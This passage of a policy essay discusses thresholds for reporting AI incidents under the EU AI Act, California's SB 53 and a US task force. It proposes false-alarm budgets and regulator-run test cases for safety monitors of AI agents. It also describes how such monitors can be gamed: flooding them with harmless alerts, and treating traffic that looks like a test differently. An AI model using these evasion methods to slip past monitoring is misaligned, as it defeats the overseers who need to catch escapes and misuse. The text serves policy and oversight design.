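The EU comes closest to setting thresholds jointly. Its legislators defined "serious incident" in the AI Act, and the Code of Practice added deadlines and detail for the most capable models. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups. The developers also had separate workshops with the experts, which critics saw as privileged access. The Commission and the member states endorsed the Code in August 2025.

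The AI Office can encourage revisions of the Code. Changing the Act's definition requires new legislation, although the Commission can explain the definition in guidelines. Neither the Code nor the Act specifies a sensitivity or false-positive rate for monitors, so the developer still sets the alarm threshold.

In California, only the legislature can change what counts as a critical safety incident, so the Office of Emergency Services cannot add the Hugging Face breach to the list of reportable events. From January 2027, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers.

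OpenAI's August 2026 proposal for mandatory monitoring of models in training and evaluation would therefore have to go through the legislature too. The company also asked for stronger protection against models getting around internal controls, and Engadget reports that it hinted state laws could become the blueprint for a national standard. The request, as quoted there, includes no minimum sensitivity. If lawmakers adopted only that wording, they would specify what developers must look for but leave them to decide how much of it their monitoring could miss.

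The White House may set a federal threshold first. The Super Intelligence Force first met on October 15, and CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that it created three committees. The committee on reporting and response, led by Emil Michael, is to work out how developers can give "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules. Users write them constantly, so a duty to report each one would overwhelm the government. "Early warnings" could also mean anything from a call about a confirmed escape to a feed of unreviewed alerts.

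Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, said on October 17 that it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's charter includes studying whether the law should require developers to disclose security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Scott Kupor, one of the force's vice-chairs, wants the government to verify companies' claims, possibly with outside auditors. These are plans, and the officials have not said how serious an event must be before a developer must report it.

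The force has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due in the first half of February 2027. Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, objects that Congress has not authorised the force's strategy. A threshold that the executive branch sets alone can change quickly to keep up with the technology, but a later administration could drop it just as quickly.

### An agreed budget for false alarms

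A threshold fixed in law goes out of date when the models or the monitors change. An adaptive scheme instead fixes the result that people want and lets the threshold move. For example, a regulator and a developer could agree on a budget of 1,000 false reports a day, the number in the worked example, for which the regulator has hired enough analysts. Each month they would compare the budget with the number that turned out to be false and adjust:

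new threshold = old threshold + *k* × (false reports − budget) ÷ budget

Here *k* controls the size of each step. If the threshold is 0.80 and *k* is 0.02, receiving 1,500 false reports a day raises the threshold to 0.81, while receiving only 500 lowers it to 0.79, so that analysts use their spare time to catch more true events. Reports that prove true do not count towards the budget, so a real outbreak of misbehaviour would not raise the threshold.

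The budget also has to grow with use. The 1,000 false reports a day come from 100 million sessions, so the parties could set the budget at ten false reports per million sessions. If sessions doubled, the budget would rise to 2,000 a day, and a law would have to specify in advance who pays for the extra analysts.

The regulator's analysts, not the developer, should decide which reports were false. Each automatic change to the threshold should also have a limit, because an attacker could trigger thousands of harmless alerts to raise it before doing something serious. The threshold for the most serious categories, such as the theft of a model's weights, should never rise automatically.

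Scheduled reviews would address what the formula cannot. The parties could review the alarm threshold every three months and whenever the developer releases a new model, and the reporting threshold once a year. Fixed dates make it less likely that thresholds will be revised only after a disaster, when everybody knows which account mattered. Reviewers should also see a sample of cases that fell just below a threshold, including some that led to no harm.

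### How to meet a precision target by missing more

A regulator tired of false alarms might instead set a precision target, requiring that at least 2.5% of a developer's alerts be true. The hypothetical monitor in the earlier table has a precision of 0.6% at its "high" setting, where it catches 60 of the 100 reportable sessions a day. The developer could spend a year building a better monitor, or it could raise the threshold to "very high" in an afternoon. Raising the threshold would increase precision to 2.9%, which meets the target, but cut the number of sessions caught to 30. The regulator's statistics would show an improvement even though the monitor missed 30 more reportable sessions every day.

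Reviewers can produce the same effect without changing the monitor. Suppose they are almost certain about 20 of the 1,081 reports in the worked example, and 18 of those are true. If they file only those 20, precision rises from 7.5% to 90%, but the regulator no longer hears about the other 63 true events.

Setting only a minimum sensitivity would create the opposite problem, because a developer could meet it by flagging everything. The regulator needs to limit both misses and false alarms, and to measure the misses itself.

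### Testing a monitor on known cases

To do this, the regulator needs the right to run its own cases through the developer's monitor. It could keep a secret set of 200 staged sessions in which an agent does something reportable, some modelled on the Hugging Face breach and the false police tip. If the staged sessions are about as hard to detect as real ones, the monitor should catch about 120 at the "high" setting and 60 at "very high". Chance would seldom move either figure by more than 14, so the regulator could easily tell the two settings apart.

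Suppose the rule is to catch at least 100 of the 200 and raise no more than 10,000 false alerts a day. "Very high" fails the first condition, "medium" and "low" fail the second, and only "high" passes. A developer that wanted fewer false alerts would have to improve its monitor.

Developers could still cheat by having the monitor apply a lower threshold to traffic that looks like a test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had done something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls for them. The regulator should send its test cases through ordinary accounts at unannounced times, and replace the cases regularly so that the developer cannot train the monitor to recognise them. Agents in a developer's internal training runs have no ordinary accounts, so an inspector would have to plant those cases on site.

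For police referrals, the regulator would also have to test the people who review the alerts, because at Tumbler Ridge the monitor worked and the decision about referral came afterwards. Reviewers could read disguised versions of the Tumbler Ridge and Texas conversations, mixed with several hundred conversations from novelists, gamers and angry teenagers, without knowing how any of them ended. The regulator could then publish how many of the harmless ones the reviewers would have sent to the police under the old and new tests.
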